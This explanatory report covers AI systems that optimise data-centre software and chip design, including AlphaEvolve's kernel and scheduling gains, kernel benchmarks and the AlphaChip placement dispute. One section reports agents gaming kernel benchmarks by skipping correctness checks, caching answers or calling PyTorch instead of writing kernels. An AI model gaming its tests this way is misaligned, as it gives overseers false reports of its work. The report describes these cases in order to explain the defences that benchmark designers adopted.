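# AI-designed data centres: how far AI systems can design and optimise the chips, buildings and power they run on

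## The parts of an AI data centre and how engineers design them

USC's *The Data Center Next Door* (2026), a guide for communities, defines a data centre as a room, building or campus that holds an organisation's computing and networking equipment. An AI data centre is filled with accelerators, which are chips for the arithmetic of AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells or the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own use. AI systems have begun to write code for the accelerators, redesign parts of the chips and help engineers plan cooling and power. They contribute more to some parts of the facility than to others, partly because a programmer can try out new code within hours, while a new substation takes years.

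### From the kernel to the grid

The innermost layer is software. An AI model runs as a long series of operations, mostly multiplications of large matrices, and a small program called a kernel carries out each operation on the accelerator. The kernel determines how to cut the matrices into pieces that fit in the chip's fast memory and in what order to process the pieces. Two kernels that give the same answer can therefore differ widely in speed.

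Accelerators sit in racks, which are cabinets with their own power supply and cooling. A rack of ordinary servers often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs, draws roughly 142 kilowatts, according to the Brookings Institution conference paper *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators increasingly pipe liquid directly to the chips.

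Short, very fast links join the accelerators within a node, and a wider network joins the nodes into a cluster. During training, thousands of accelerators keep exchanging the model's parameters and intermediate results. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* treats the network as one of the main factors in how much computing a cluster actually delivers, because congestion leaves expensive chips idle.

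The racks sit in a building with pumps, heat exchangers, transformers and backup generators. A substation and high-voltage lines outside the fence connect the site to the grid. Some operators build their own power plants instead of using the grid, or in addition to it. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reported that utilities cannot add equipment fast enough to meet demand, and PJM, the largest American grid operator, has proposed that when the grid is under high stress, it should first cut off data centres without their own generation.

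Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a representative campus for training AI models that draws 200 megawatts in total. About 167 megawatts of that reaches the computing equipment, enough for roughly 1,170 of the Nvidia racks.

| Part of a 200-megawatt campus | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment (accelerators, network, storage) | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Facility (building, cooling, electrical plant) | $2.2 billion | 27% |
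| Power infrastructure (substations, transmission upgrades, grid connection) | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | 100% |

These figures are benchmarks, not the accounts of a real site. In an earlier draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (March 2026), Van Nieuwerburgh reached the same totals from round unit costs. He priced the 200-megawatt facility at $11 million per megawatt. He assumed that GPUs would take up 70 per cent of the capacity and priced the computing equipment at $40 million per megawatt of that share. Had he assumed 80 per cent, the computing equipment would have cost $6.4 billion instead of $5.6 billion. The $0.4 billion for power covers the connection to the grid, and building a dedicated power station would presumably cost more.

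The cost split leaves out software, but software affects how much work the largest item in it can do. Kernels that got 1 per cent more work from the same chips would be equivalent to adding roughly $56 million of equipment on such a campus. Power accounts for a twentieth of the cost, but nothing else can run without it, and its value to the owner has little to do with its price.

### How a chip project runs

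Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which simulates a design, checks it and turns it into a layout. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as a series of handoffs in which each stage takes files from the stage before and passes on a more physical description of the same circuit. The files have to be consistent, because an out-of-date list of timing constraints can spoil a layout even when the circuit itself is right.

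Engineers first decide on the chip's architecture, including which computing units it will contain, how much memory sits beside them, how data moves between the two and what clock rate to aim for. They then write the design as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog. RTL describes what the circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle. It looks like a program, but it describes pieces of hardware that all operate at once.

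Verification means showing that a design meets its specification before anyone manufactures it. It begins as soon as there is RTL to test and continues almost to the end of the project. Engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares the outputs with those of a trusted reference. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) points out that a passing simulation shows only how the circuit behaves in the cases that someone ran. Engineers can also use formal methods, which may prove that a property holds in all cases, but only if they have written the property and the assumptions correctly.

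In synthesis, an EDA tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Placement then gives every gate and memory block a position on the silicon, and routing draws the metal wires that join them. The engineers learn only at this point how long the wires are, and so whether each signal will arrive in time. At a clock speed of 1.5 gigahertz, a signal has about two thirds of a nanosecond to arrive.

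Designers judge the result by its power, performance and area (PPA). Improving one often worsens another, because a circuit that multiplies faster usually needs more gates, which take up more area and draw more power. If one path through the chip turns out to be too slow, engineers may have to rewrite the RTL and repeat much of the verification and layout. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report on a chip-design agent from the company Verkor, describes such last-minute changes as the most expensive and painful part of the process.

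At tape-out, the team sends the finished layout to the manufacturer. The manufacturer makes a set of masks, which carry the circuit's pattern, and uses them to fabricate the first chips. During bring-up, engineers mount the chips on boards, switch them on and check whether they run real software. A serious bug at this stage can force a re-spin, in which the team corrects the layout, has new masks made and waits for new chips. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of one mask set for a 2-nanometre manufacturing process at an estimated $30 million or more.

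The same engineers estimate that a leading-edge chip takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. They present these figures as common knowledge and cite no survey, and Verkor has a commercial interest in making conventional design look slow, so the figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. The same caution applies to verification's share of total spending, which Krishna and colleagues say is often put at over half. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead measures verification's share of the design cycle, which it puts at more than 60 per cent, but verification is the largest item on either measure.

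Verification still lets errors through. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey by the Wilson Research Group in which only 14 per cent of chip projects reported success with their first silicon and 75 per cent ran late. An EDA vendor sponsored the survey and respondents assessed their own projects, so it cannot show how well any particular method works. If verification does take half of the budget, an AI system that wrote RTL for free would still leave at least half of the cost, because engineers would have to verify the code even if it looked perfect.

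### The loop of proposing and scoring

Nearly all automated design, from kernels to cooling plant, follows the same loop. A program proposes a design, and an evaluator (an automatic test or simulator) scores it. The program keeps the best designs so far, uses them to make new proposals, and repeats until the score is good enough or the budget runs out. The proposer may be a language model, a reinforcement-learning system or a much older search method. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), for instance, language models propose code and automated evaluators check it. A person has to start the loop, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists what that person supplies: task instructions, initial code and the evaluator.

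Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tried three open-source versions of the loop on ten problems in computer systems. One problem was to finish a computing job by a deadline as cheaply as possible on rented machines. Cloud companies sell spare machines at 60 to 90 per cent off, but may take them back at any moment, so a scheduling policy has to decide when to gamble on a cheap machine and when to pay full price. The loop ran as follows:

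1. A prompt generator assembled the problem statement, the relevant code and some earlier attempts.
2. A language model wrote a new policy or revised an old one.
3. The evaluator ran the policy in a simulator, on records of when cheap machines had been available. It accepted only policies that met every deadline, and scored them by the money they saved.
4. A store kept each policy with its score and the evaluator's comments.
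5. A selector chose which stored policies the model would see next.

A hundred rounds took about five hours and cost less than $30. That excludes the time people spend specifying the problem and building the evaluator, which Cheng and colleagues put at between a few hours and a few days. The best policy saved on average 6 per cent more than the best published one, which human researchers had designed. On another of the ten problems, moving data cheaply between clouds, the loop failed to improve on the human solution.

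The loop needs a fast evaluator. Running a hundred rounds in five hours allows three minutes a round. If each round took a day, the same search would last more than three months, and if each required a manufactured chip, at say three months apiece, it would last 25 years. Designers therefore score their candidates in simulators, which can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system because they leave out detail. One of the ten studies used 168 lines of code to simulate a cluster of GPUs serving a language model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to build a simulator that is accurate and needs little computation for complex systems such as operating systems and databases.

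The loop also needs a score that matches the real aim, because the search will pursue whatever the score rewards. Another of the ten problems concerned reordering the rows and columns of a table so that a language model reading it could reuse more of its earlier computation. The evaluator computed

score = 0.95 × (share of computation reused) + 0.05 × 1 / (1 + running time).

The second term can never exceed 0.05, so a program that gave up six percentage points of reuse could not make up for that loss, no matter how fast it ran. A person set this trade-off by choosing the weights, and it may be the right one.

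Chip design makes both needs harder to meet. *Verilog-Evolve* (2026) uses this loop to improve Verilog code. Its evaluator simulates each candidate to see whether it works, synthesises it to count its gates and wires, and estimates its timing with a quick substitute for the full industrial analysis. The substitute keeps the loop fast, but a candidate can score well and then miss its timing once it has a real layout. Wang warns that an optimiser with access to the design's constraints could also "solve" a timing problem by relaxing the clock, and recommends that the system proposing a change be unable to alter the test it must pass.

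### What "AI-designed" can mean

People use "AI-designed" for three different claims. The most modest is that AI tuned one component. Engineers first decide what the component does and where it fits, and the AI system then searches for a better version of it. This claim is the best established of the three. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google has deployed AlphaEvolve-optimised algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure.

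A larger claim is that AI carried out a whole design task under human direction. Here an agent, a language model that works through many steps with tools such as compilers and simulators, takes a specification and returns a finished design. Design Conductor turned a 219-word requirements document into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. *ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that likewise went from a specification written by people to a fully routed layout, with no human intervention once the task had begun.

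Even researchers' scales for chip-design automation stop short of the most ambitious claim, that AI decided what to build. Zang and colleagues grade automation from L0, layout by hand, to L4. At L2, the AI predicts results or tunes settings while a human runs the project. At L3, agents carry out tasks and a human monitors them. At L4, which they place in the future, the AI runs the entire flow from RTL to layout, but a human still defines the intent.

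Verkor's engineers decided what Design Conductor 2.0 would build, and the agent worked out the architecture within the limits they set. In their instructions, they asked for an accelerator that implements TurboQuant, Google's method for compressing the working memory of a language model. They chose the FPGA (a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), the clock rate of 125 megahertz, the number format and the language model for the demonstration, and they told the agent to leave out error handling. The agent also made some decisions that a senior engineer would normally make, such as building its own library of arithmetic units to get better timing than the FPGA's ready-made ones could give.

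## Software that runs the chips: kernels and job scheduling

Software is the easiest layer of a data centre to automate, because engineers can test a change quickly and undo it with little effort. They can compile a new kernel, check its results and time it within minutes, usually on the same kind of chip that will run it in service. If a new version causes trouble in a live system, they can reinstall the old one. Errors that nobody notices are more dangerous, because a kernel that gives wrong results only for rare inputs could spoil weeks of training before anyone traced the fault.

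AI systems have improved both kernels and the schedulers that decide which machine runs which job. The best-documented results from live systems come from Google's AlphaEvolve agent.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve applies the loop of proposing and scoring to computer code. An engineer supplies the initial code, known as the seed program, which must compile and solve the problem, even if badly (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). The engineer also marks which blocks of code the system may change. The evaluator may return several scores for each program, where higher is better.

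AlphaEvolve begins each round by drawing one program to improve, and a few others as inspiration, from a database of past attempts. It then assembles them into a prompt. The example prompt in Google DeepMind's May 2025 white paper shows the earlier programs with their scores, then the current program, then a request for a new idea. Engineers can add background material such as equations or research papers. A language model can also write part of the instructions, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a separate database.

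The language model returns a set of edits. Each edit contains a passage of the existing code and its replacement, so the model can change three lines of a long file without rewriting the rest. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, to produce many candidates and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer but better ones.

AlphaEvolve then applies the edits and runs the evaluator. To save time, engineers can arrange the tests so that a candidate reaches the harder, slower ones only after passing the easier ones. Another language model can grade desirable qualities that are hard to compute, such as the simplicity of the code.

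The new program goes into the database with its scores. If the system kept only the top scorer, it would soon be trying small variations on a single idea, so the database combines two older methods from evolutionary computing. One keeps the best program of each type, for example the best short program and the best long one. The other divides the programs into separate populations that evolve side by side. The next round draws on this mix of programs.

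Stronger language models have made the loop of proposing and testing code practical even when each test needs a lot of computing. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals, so each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals, so it can spend on the order of 100 hours of computing on a single proposal.

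Google DeepMind also tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time and running the reduced versions on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when the model always started from the same seed program, when the prompt lacked background, and when only a small model wrote the code. These tests used Gemini 2.0, and newer models may need less scaffolding. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, compared fixed evolutionary loops with general coding agents, which decide for themselves what to change and when to test it. The agents included OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra.

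Overall the agents matched or beat the fixed loops, but the results varied by problem. On a factory-scheduling problem, OpenEvolve, an open-source program built on the same idea as AlphaEvolve, came closer to the best known solutions than an agent using the same language model. The agents did better at improving an expert-written solver for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, but their gains were no larger than a person could get by adjusting one of the solver's parameters. When the agents had to write solvers from scratch, they beat the human-designed ones on factory scheduling but fell far behind on the harder problems. Much of the quality of an evolved program therefore comes from the human work in the program it starts from.

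### The Borg scheduling rule

Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processor cores are still idle, and nobody can use those cores until a job finishes. Google calls such capacity stranded. Borg can reduce stranded capacity by choosing machines whose free cores and memory match what the job needs.

AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using and arrived at a short formula. For each machine, let *c* be the fraction of its free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. Then

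score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Borg's other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more than 2 when they differ, so the formula penalises lopsided fits. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free gives *c* = *m* = 0.5 and a score of −3. A machine with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free gives *c* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.25, for a score of about −4.6. Borg would pick the first machine, which would still have 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, enough for another job of the same size. The second machine would have had 1 core and 48 gigabytes left, a combination few jobs could use.

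Google scored candidate rules in a simulator using past records of its workloads, then tested the best one on recent records that the search had not used. After Google deployed the rule worldwide, measurements agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, which the previous production rule would have left stranded. By May 2025 the rule had been running for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind.

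The evidence for this result is unusually good because it includes measurements after deployment as well as a simulation, though Google took the measurements itself, on its own mix of jobs. A bad formula could not send a job to a machine without room for it, because Borg first works out which machines can run the job and the formula only ranks those. Google preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read a few lines of code, predict their effect and fix them.

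### How a kernel gets faster

An accelerator can usually multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its main memory. Most kernel optimisation therefore involves fetching each number less often, or fetching it while the chip is doing other calculations.

The standard technique is tiling. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 69 billion multiplications. A kernel that fetched both numbers from main memory for each multiplication would make about 137 billion fetches. A tiled kernel copies a block of each matrix, say 128 by 128, into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units and uses each number 128 times before discarding it. That reduces the fetches to about 1.1 billion. Larger tiles reduce fetches further, as long as they fit in the fast memory. The best tile size also depends on the shape of the matrices, the dimensions of the chip's multiplication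 unit and how much of the fast memory is already in use.

Fusing kernels removes a different kind of memory traffic. If one kernel multiplies two matrices, a second adds a constant and a third sets negative values to zero, the first two each write a full matrix to main memory for the next to read back. A fused kernel does all three operations on a tile while the tile is in fast memory, and writes only the final result to main memory. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention operation in language models, works this way to avoid writing out a table with an entry for every pair of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text.

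A cryptographic kernel shows what an AI system can find with such techniques. Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data, starting from code that experts had already tuned. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* gives the time saved at each step for one operation:

- AlphaEvolve unrolled a loop, so that eight passes shared data that the old code had loaded afresh on every pass. The time fell from 10 milliseconds to 7.8.
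- It split a large block of data in two, which let the compiler load part of the data while the chip worked on the rest. The time fell to 6.3 milliseconds.
- It removed a conversion to 8-bit integers. The inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the existing 16-bit format could already represent exactly, so the conversion achieved nothing. This change nearly halved the remaining time.

Within a day, a search on 100 TPUs cut the running time of the complete operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. Two other operations became only 1.18 and 1.31 times as fast. The evaluator timed every candidate on a real chip and checked it with random inputs, but a programmer still reviewed the winning code before merging it. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, automatically checking that the old and new code always do the same thing is an unsolved research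 problem.

### Why a 23 per cent gain became 1 per cent

AlphaEvolve's best-known kernel result concerns the tile sizes of a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. Engineers could either search for the best tile size each time the matrices changed shape, which interrupted research, or write a general rule by hand, which took months. AlphaEvolve searched for a better general rule. As with Borg, the search could not break anything important, because tile size affects the speed of the multiplication and leaves the mathematical operation unchanged.

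Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work on and kept the other half for testing. The evaluator measured running time on real TPUs. Google DeepMind reports that the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule than with the one Google's experts had designed, and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent.

The gap between the two figures follows from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes:

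reduction in total time = (part's share of total time) × (reduction in the part's own time)

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 per cent less time, so to save 1 per cent overall, the original kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of training time. Even eliminating that time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent. Google does not publish the share, and the calculation assumes that the kernel's work did not overlap with anything else, but different details would still leave little to gain from speeding up this kernel alone.

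Speeding up one kernel speeds up the whole model by less, because the kernel takes up only part of the running time. AlphaEvolve made a version of FlashAttention 32 per cent faster on GPUs, for one configuration of a model that Google serves at scale, and sped up the code around it by 15 per cent. Google DeepMind gives no figure for how much faster the whole model ran. AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's output, which programmers rarely touch. These edits could have introduced errors, so human experts had to confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

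Saving one per cent of a large training run is still worthwhile, and the saving in engineers' time may matter as much. This kind of tuning previously took several months of effort according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google's announcement, but both report that AlphaEvolve needed days. A company that designs new chips every year or two must retune its kernels each time, and it could now also tune kernels that were never worth an expert's time.

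### Caches, databases and outside users

By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve as a regular engineering tool. It had changed a TPU circuit and worked on two common storage problems, one of which was cache replacement. A cache is a small, fast store of recently used data, and its replacement policy decides what to discard when it is full. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve helped find more efficient policies in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. It does not say how much more efficient they are.

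The other problem concerned Spanner, Google's globally distributed database. Spanner saves new data in sorted batches and later merges them, a process known as compaction. Each merge rewrites stored data, so the database may write the same item many times. Engineers call the ratio of data written to data the user asked to write "write amplification". AlphaEvolve changed the rules that govern compaction and reduced this ratio by 20 per cent. Google does not give the starting ratio or say what the change saved in machines or money. AlphaEvolve also suggested compiler strategies that made software take up nearly 9 per cent less storage.

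Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. The announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), quotes the payments company Klarna as saying that it doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. AlphaEvolve's search covered nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write kernels for the AMD GPUs in its Frontier supercomputer, but does not report a speed-up. These are customers' statements in a sales announcement, and the doubling may mean that Klarna's old pipeline was obviously wasteful. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says its engineers still choose the benchmark, review the code and decide what to release, much as Google's do.

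### Measuring how well models write kernels

Google's results come from long searches on problems its engineers selected. Benchmarks instead give many models the same set of tasks, which shows how often the models fail.

KernelBench, a benchmark that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025, set the pattern for later ones. It contains 250 tasks written in PyTorch, the most common programming library for AI models. The easiest tasks involve one operation, harder ones involve a sequence of operations, and the hardest involve a complete model architecture. For each task, an AI model has to write kernels that give the same results as the PyTorch code but run faster. The main measure, fast_p, is the percentage of kernels that are both correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch, so fast_1 is the percentage that are correct and faster than PyTorch.

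The first models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), a paper on an AI system for research. With one attempt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 per cent on single operations and 36 per cent on sequences. Ten rounds of feedback raised its score on sequences to 72 per cent without any change to the model. One likely reason for the low scores was a lack of examples in the training data. CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's GPUs, made up about 0.07 per cent of a large collection of code used for training. The models also rarely used the chips' dedicated matrix units.

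Since then, writing a working kernel has become much less of an obstacle. *D2K-Bench* (2026) gave five models 26 tasks on Nvidia's B200 GPU, with and without expert guidance on the algorithm, data movement and low-level tricks. Without guidance, the models produced correct kernels in 93.1 per cent of the 130 combinations of model and task. Guidance raised that to 98.5 per cent and improved speed by more, raising the benchmark's performance score from 1.46 to 1.95. The models could implement much of an expert's design that they had not come up with themselves, although they still left parts out.

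### Speed-ups that were not real

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that turned PyTorch operations into kernels. Sakana reported that some of the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the originals. Outside programmers reran the code and soon found that at least one of these kernels was slower than the PyTorch version. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the test's memory handling that let some kernels avoid the check on their answers. The system had not been instructed to do this, but kernels that skipped the work scored very well.

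Later projects have had the same problem. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. The test timed each kernel repeatedly on the same inputs. The agent's kernel did the calculation once, stored the answer and returned the stored copy each time after that. All the answers were correct, so the kernel passed, but it would be useless in a real model, where the inputs keep changing. The engineers then added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions. Testing with new inputs on each run would be a stronger defence, because it would not depend on the agent obeying the rules.

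Other tricks exploit the check for correctness instead of the timing. A model can write code that works only for the numbers in the test, or call PyTorch's own kernel instead of writing one. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) found that Qwen3.7-Max, a Chinese model, passed 84.8 per cent of the correctness checks, but its measured use of the required kernel language was only 43.8 per cent. Falling back on PyTorch may be sensible engineering, but a benchmark that counts it as a success overstates how well the model writes kernels.

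Benchmark designers have changed their tests in response. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) adds hidden tests that transform the inputs in four ways, which catches kernels tailored to particular input values. It also uses a fairer baseline, PyTorch with TF32 turned on. TF32 is a shorter number format, and Nvidia's GPUs can multiply matrices much faster if they first round 32-bit numbers to it. A PyTorch user can turn this on with a single setting. With the setting off, GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, produced kernels that were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch overall. With it on, the figure fell to 0.88, so the kernels took about 14 per cent longer than PyTorch.

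That result may understate what AI can do with kernels. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, and the test did not let models revise their kernels after seeing errors, which is how AlphaEvolve and similar systems get most of their gains. *KernelBench-Verified* notes that revision would probably improve the scores, but could also let models work out from their failures what the hidden tests contain. The drop from 1.43 to 0.88 shows that a reported speed-up means little unless the baseline is code a competent engineer would actually use. The Gemini and Borg results meet that standard because both compare AlphaEvolve's work with code Google was running at the time.

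Benchmark tasks have also become more like the kernels that companies need. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* draws its tasks from records of about 20 deployed models on more than 10,000 accelerators, and covers 30 operations in 440 of the most heavily used shapes. A plain average over tasks would count a rare, trivial operation as heavily as the attention kernel that takes up much of the running time, even though, by Amdahl's law, speeding up the rare operation would save little time overall.

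### Success rates inside OpenAI

Kernels suit AI because a test can score them. Engineers at an AI company also do a lot of work that is harder to score, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its agents perform on that work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which count the tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

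| Type of task | Period | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March → October 2026 | 23% → 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March → October 2026 | 13% → 35% |

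Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users. It includes kernels and the software that groups requests, divides memory among them and spreads the work over many chips. A change that speeds up one request may slow down others, and some faults appear only under heavy traffic. These are plausible reasons for the low success rate, but they are inferred from the nature of the work, and the figures do not establish a cause. Monitoring a training run is easier than building a system that keeps working, because the agent mostly has to notice that something has gone wrong.

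The other 75 per cent of inference tasks, which Udinmwen (2026) describes as failures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, include any on which an engineer stepped in to correct the agent, even if the agent wrote most of the code. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rates could have risen since March partly because people learned what to delegate.

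OpenAI already relies on agents for some of the work of keeping ChatGPT fast. In November 2026 it described its Performance Factory, a set of automated workflows for finding and fixing slowdowns. When an alert fires, agents look for the cause, and an adversarial review challenges their diagnosis before they attempt a repair. OpenAI calls the repair the hard part, which is consistent with its agents' greater success at monitoring than at writing serving code.

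## Arranging a chip's blocks with reinforcement learning

Since 2020 Google has used a reinforcement-learning system, now called AlphaChip, for part of placement, the stage that sets where each component goes on the chip. Researchers still disagree about whether it beats older methods, partly because layouts are slow to test. Electronic design automation (EDA) tools can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement, so AlphaChip learns from a quick approximate score.

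### The placement problem

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing units, and lay out each block separately. A block contains up to a few hundred macros (large ready-made components, mostly memory arrays) and millions of standard cells (single logic gates). Standard cells are so small that software can treat them as points and spread them out mathematically. Macros are large enough to obstruct each other, and their positions determine where the cells can go.

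Connected components should sit close together, because long wires slow signals down and use power. But packing everything tightly can cause congestion, where too many wires need the same space and some have to take detours. Engineers measure timing by slack, the time a signal has to spare. A signal that must arrive within 1,000 picoseconds but takes 1,080 has a slack of −80 picoseconds. The worst negative slack is the slack of the most overdue signal, and the total negative slack is the sum for all the late signals.

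Nobody can try every layout, because even 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 cells can be arranged in more than 10^2,500 ways. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout. It sometimes also accepts changes that make the layout worse, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a layout that no small change would improve. Analytical placers such as RePlAce, from the University of California San Diego, instead move all the components at once, treating them as electric charges that repel each other.

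Engineers also place macros by hand. This takes months according to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the Google paper in *Nature* that made AlphaChip known, but hours to days for complex projects according to *MacroAgent* (Jiang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Google's figure covers many rounds of revision, which may explain much of the difference.

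### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip treats placement as a game in which each move puts one macro on a grid. The state, or the information available before each move, includes the netlist, the component sizes, the macros already placed and the macro to place next. The action is the choice of a grid cell. Google's grids averaged about 30 rows and 30 columns. AlphaChip places the largest macros first, while there is still room for them. A mask rules out any cell where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense.

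After AlphaChip places the last macro, a simpler program places the standard cells, which it has grouped into a few thousand clusters. It models the wires as springs that pull connected components together. AlphaChip receives a reward only after this step, so it has to learn from a single number which of perhaps several hundred moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method for needing many examples as a result.

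A graph neural network represents the netlist by giving each component a list of numbers, which at first describe only that component's size, type, position and connections. The network then repeatedly updates each connection from the two components it joins, and each component from the average of its connections. After a few rounds, a memory array's numbers also reflect the components further along its wires. Another network uses this information to assign a probability to every grid cell.

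Google's engineers first trained the graph network to predict the scores of 10,000 existing placements. They then pre-trained the whole system on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours so that it could apply what it learned to new blocks. The pre-trained system can place an unfamiliar block in under a second, and up to six hours of fine-tuning on that block can improve the result. In Google's tests, 24 hours of training from scratch gave worse scores than 12 hours of fine-tuning.

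### The reward

The reward in the *Nature* paper is

reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

where λ and γ are weights. To estimate the length of a wire, AlphaChip draws the smallest rectangle around the components that the wire joins, and adds its width and height. Congestion is the average over the most crowded tenth of the grid.

Suppose a cluster of logic sits in the middle of a grid of five rows and five columns. One wire joins it to memory A, and another joins it to both A and memory B. If the memories sit directly to its left and right, the first wire's rectangle is 2 cells wide and 1 high, and the second's is 3 wide and 1 high. Adding the widths and heights gives 3 + 4 = 7. If the memories are in opposite corners, the total is 6 + 10 = 16. The table scales these totals to 0.07 and 0.16 and uses assumed values for congestion and density.

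| Layout | Wirelength | Congestion | Density | Cost if λ = γ = 0.01 | Cost if λ = γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories beside the logic | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.085 | 0.82 |
| Memories in the corners | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.169 | 0.61 |

AlphaChip's reward is the negative of the cost, so the tight layout would score higher with the smaller weights and the spread-out one with the larger weights. The *Nature* paper gives both weights as 0.01. Later tests in San Diego used 0.5, partly on the advice of Google engineers.

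### What Google reported

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with RePlAce and with Google's own engineers on five TPU blocks. They judged three of RePlAce's five layouts unusable because of late signals or congestion. AlphaChip's layouts had better worst slack than the engineers' on all five blocks and used less power on three, including 12 per cent less on one, but their total negative slack was worse on three. These results broadly support the paper's claim of layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones, though outsiders cannot repeat the test because the blocks are proprietary.

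The group's earlier preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also compared the method with simulated annealing. Annealing ran for 18 hours and AlphaChip for six, but the annealed layouts had 14.4 per cent more wirelength and 24.1 per cent more congestion.

### How the dispute unfolded

Google released code for the method in January 2022. By then a second team at Google had argued in a paper that a better version of annealing beat the method. Google declined to publish the paper, saying the data did not support its conclusions. In February 2023 a group at San Diego published the first outside re-evaluation, which it later expanded into *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The group found that both annealing and a commercial placer did better than Google's code.

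Igor Markov, a specialist in placement, combined the two critical studies into a broader critique, *The False Dawn* (2023), which argued that errors undermined the *Nature* paper. In September 2023, *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in question and began an investigation. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Google DeepMind announced the addendum, the name AlphaChip and the release of a pre-trained version in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

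The addendum did not satisfy Markov, who objected in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that it gave results for only one more proprietary block. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that *Nature* had reviewed their original paper a second time and found little to correct. Markov had also repeated fraud allegations from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny any fraud and cite a court declaration according to which the employee said he had no evidence of it.

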